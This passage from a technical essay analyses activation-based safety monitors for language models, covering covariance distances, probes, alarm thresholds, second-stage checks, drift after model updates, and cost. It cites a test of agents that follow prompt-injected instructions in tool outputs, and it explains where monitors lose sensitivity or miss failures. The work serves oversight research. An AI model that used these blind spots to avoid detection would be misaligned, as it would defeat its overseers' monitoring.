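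A covariance monitor can also either average its scores over tokens or take the maximum. With 4,096 Gaussian coordinates, a monitor that scores one token needs a threshold of 4,310 on the squared distance for a false positive rate of 1%. If it takes the highest score among 900,000 independent tokens, the threshold must rise to about 4,620 to keep that rate. The shift it detects half the time grows from 14.6 to about 23 standard deviations. Real activations include extreme outliers, such as the massive activations at the first token, so the loss of sensitivity would probably be larger.

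Fitting a covariance matrix to long prompts should be easier than training a probe on them, because the matrix can be computed from running sums that use each activation only once, while probe training uses the same activations many times.

### What counts as one alarm

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested probes on an AI agent that received malicious instructions in the output of its tools. The probes read the agent's activations just after the instructions arrived and predicted whether it would follow them. The agent attempted each test case ten times. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92 over individual attempts, but at a threshold meant to raise false alarms in at most 5% of cases, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the instructions at least once.

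A few safe attempts with very high scores can cause such a failure, as in the earlier example with an AUROC of 0.95 and a recall of zero. In another of Gao's tests, training a probe to perform well at low false positive rates lowered its AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918 but raised its recall at the 10% setting from 77.8% to 81.1%.

Gao argues that developers should count false alarms per task, because a task is what someone has to review or interrupt. False alarms accumulate over attempts as they do over tokens. If each of ten attempts has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 40.1%, and if the attempts are dependent, it could be between 5% and 50%. For a chatbot, the natural unit would usually be a conversation, so the developer should set the threshold on one score per conversation.

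The number of independent conversations limits how much evidence a calibration set contains, and a thousand tokens from one conversation still count as one observation. Suppose a developer sets the threshold at the highest score among m independent acceptable conversations. The probability that the true false positive rate (FPR) exceeds a target p is then at most (1 − p)ᵐ. To keep this probability below 5%, the developer needs 59 conversations for a target FPR of 5%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. One of Gao's tests had only 23 independent acceptable cases, too few to set a threshold for either a 5% or a 10% FPR.

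Even with enough cases, the guarantee holds only if later traffic resembles the calibration set. In the test with malicious instructions, thresholds intended for a 10% false alarm rate produced rates of 18.7% to 20.0%. As in the image tests, false alarms were also spread unevenly across types of case. A monitor based on the visible text flagged 2.7% of harmless cases overall but 14.3% of those involving the messaging service Slack.

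Activations may still be useful for alarms despite these results. When Gao predicted whether a model would refuse a request, adding activations to a text-based monitor raised recall at the 5% setting from 61% to 72%.

A robot experiment also produced a high AUROC with too many alarms. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, trained a probe to recognize the moments before a simulated robot arm fails at a task. When they covered part of the camera image, the probe separated those moments from earlier ones with an AUROC of 0.972. With unaltered images, it issued an average of 3.32 warnings per episode. Some may have been justified, since the robot failed 43 of 100 tasks. But there were far more warnings than failures, even though Mahato and Ren had set the threshold on the same runs.

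### Forty-five true alarms among 100,000

Suppose an assistant handles 10 million conversations, 100 of them bad, and a monitor has a recall of 45% and a false positive rate of 1%. That recall is about the average Feng and colleagues measured for a guard model combined with the Mahalanobis distance. The monitor would raise 45 true alarms and about 100,000 false ones, so roughly one alarm in 2,200 would be true. At two minutes per alarm, reviewing them all would take more than 3,300 hours.

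A second check therefore has to reject nearly all the false alarms. This table assumes that it keeps 90% of the true ones:

| False alarms that pass the second check | False alarms left | True alarms left | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5,000 | 40 | 0.8% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 40 | 4% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 40 | 29% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 40 | 80% |

For half of the remaining alarms to be true, a filter can let through no more than about one false alarm in 2,500. The language-model judge in TrajGuard reduced false positives from 18.4% to 1.0%, so it let through about one in 18. At that rate, it would leave more than 5,000 false alarms here.

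The developer has to measure the second check's accuracy on conversations that the first monitor flagged, because these may be harder to judge than ordinary ones. A check that uses different information is most likely to catch the first monitor's mistakes. According to *Detecting High Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, one probe classified "I took my food delivery via the emergency exit" as high-stakes, presumably because of the word "emergency". A language model that reads the whole sentence should be able to recognize this as a false alarm. The same post reports that probes and language models worked better in sequence than alone.

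No second check can recover the 55 bad conversations that the first monitor missed. But an automatic second check that takes little compute lets the developer lower the first monitor's threshold. If the first monitor flags 5% of conversations, running the second model on only those takes about a twentieth of the compute needed to run it on all of them. A lower threshold would suit the Mahalanobis distance, which improved recall on Feng and colleagues' benchmark much more at an FPR of 2% than at 0.5%.

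Kramár and colleagues built a two-stage system of this kind. The probe decides the clear cases and sends the uncertain ones, fewer than 10% of prompts, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination had a slightly lower error than Flash alone, though the difference is within the margin of error, and it ran at about one-fiftieth of the cost. Anthropic's earlier system used separate classifier models without a probe. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that this system needed 23.7% more computation and increased refusals by 0.38% of 5,000 sampled conversations. At that rate, there would be 38,000 additional refusals over 10 million conversations.

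### When the model or its users change

A covariance monitor compares new activations with statistics from an earlier time. New weights, a new prompt format or a new group of users can move the activations, and the Mahalanobis distance adds up even small movements over thousands of coordinates. This table shows what happens to a monitor with an original FPR of 1% if the mean of each of 4,096 independent Gaussian coordinates moves by the same amount:

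| Shift in each coordinate, in standard deviations | FPR of the distance monitor | Typical FPR of a probe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 3% | 1.3% |
| 0.2 | 30% | 1.7% |
| 0.3 | 94% | 2.1% |

The probe measures only one direction, so it picks up little of the shift unless the shift aligns with that direction. (The last column assumes that the two are unrelated and that the shift raises the probe's score.) The distance monitor's FPR also depends on spread, rising to about 46% if every variance grows by 5% and falling to about one in a million if every variance shrinks by 5%. In the second case, the monitor misses failures that it would previously have caught.

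In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) applied real updates to two open models and measured the effect on four kinds of trained probe, leaving the probes unchanged. Quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, lowered the AUROC by at least 0.05 in 0.8% to 3.3% of tests. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, did so in 43% to 54%. After fine-tuning, about one probe in seven had an AUROC below 0.70.

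AUROC again understated the loss. Across all updates, the median AUROC of probes for high-stakes situations fell by only 0.014, but their median recall at a 1% FPR fell by 11.7 percentage points.

New probes trained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance, so fine-tuning had mostly moved the information without destroying it. Duan also repaired the old probes without labels by running the same prompts through the old and new models, fitting a map from the new activations to the old ones, and applying the old probe to the mapped activations. In all 111 cases that needed repair, this recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or brought AUROC back above 0.70.

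Duan didn't test covariance distances, and the table suggests they may become outdated faster than probes. Even quantization could be a problem, since rounding errors can add variance in directions where the reference set has almost none.

If steering and monitoring share statistics, both can go wrong without an alarm. In the earlier example of In-Distribution Steering, the mean is (0, 0), the region has radius 2 and steering is along the first coordinate. The method pushes the activation (−5, 1) by 6.73, to the far edge of the region. If an update moves all activations 3 units to the right, the same prompt produces (−2, 1) and the true center of the wanted behavior becomes (3, 0). With the old statistics, the method pushes by only 3.73 and stops 1.27 units short of the new center along the steering direction. The monitor doesn't detect this because the distance from the old mean before steering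 has fallen from 5.1 to 2.2, and the leftover distance, which ignores movement along the steering direction, is still 1.

Refitting the statistics once after a model update can repair both steering and monitoring. The developer runs the updated model on the stored reference examples, checks that its behavior is still acceptable, and recomputes the mean and covariance. The steering vector, the region's edge and the alarm threshold also came from the old activations, so they need updating too. Duan's map is less useful when steering and monitoring share statistics. It lets developers use an old monitor on new activations, but steering has to edit the new activations themselves, which would require a map in the opposite direction.

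Refitting automatically on recent traffic is risky. If an update has made the model misbehave, its bad replies become part of the reference set, and both the steering region and the monitor move to include them. Similarly, AdaptiveGuard trains on prompts that its detector flags, so without a review it could learn to treat harmless but unusual requests as attacks. New users may still justify new reference examples, as the Swahili false positives did, but someone has to check them first.

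The average squared distance can help a developer decide when to refit. In the example with 4,096 coordinates, a shift of 0.1 standard deviations in each coordinate raises this average by 41. The average over 1,000 conversations has a standard error of about 3, so the shift would be obvious, though the average would not show whether it was harmful.

Another approach is to describe activations in a way that changes less between models. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) replaces each activation with its angles to the activations of a few hundred fixed examples. When applied to a different model, probes trained on these angles kept, on average, at least 85% of their above-chance AUROC. They also degraded less than ordinary probes after fine-tuning. The method sometimes fails. For example, a transferred probe for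 correct mathematical answers was close to chance on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, where a newly trained probe had an AUROC of about 0.79.

A developer could compute a mean and covariance from these angles and perhaps refit the monitor less often. But these statistics, like RTV's, couldn't directly define a steering region, so the more portable monitor would need statistics separate from those used for steering.

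### Memory and compute

Reading activations costs almost nothing. On a 7-billion-parameter model, Gao found no measurable delay from capturing one layer's activations for a single request, and a delay of 0.067% for eight requests at once. The cost of the score depends on how much of the covariance matrix the monitor uses. For an activation with 4,096 coordinates and four bytes per number, the approximate costs are:

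| Form of the covariance matrix | Numbers stored per layer | Memory per layer | Multiplications per activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full matrix | 16.8 million | 67 MB | 16.8 million |
| 32 directions | 131,000 | 0.5 MB | 131,000 |
| Diagonal only | 4,096 | 16 KB | 8,000 |

An 8-billion-parameter model performs roughly 8 billion multiplications per token, so using a full matrix at one layer adds about 0.2%. Using one at each of 32 layers adds nearly 7% and takes 2.1 GB of memory, still much less than a second model of similar size would need. A monitor that scores only the last token of each reply would need far less computation.

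The diagonal form takes the least compute, but it misses unusual combinations of ordinary values, such as (2, −2) in the first two-dimensional example. A low-rank form misses deviations outside its chosen directions unless the monitor also records the length of the component outside those directions, as PRISM does.

Sharing saves the most computation when the steering method already uses a full matrix. With a conceptor, the monitoring score adds only about 4,096 multiplications per activation, but it adds the full 16.8 million if the monitor uses different shrinkage. In-Distribution Steering already works in a reduced set of directions, so reusing its distance takes little computation.

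Refitting also takes little compute. Inverting a matrix of this size takes tens of billions of operations, about as many as the model performs on ten tokens. Most of the compute goes to running the model on the reference set again, and a developer who uses the same statistics for steering and monitoring has to do that only once.
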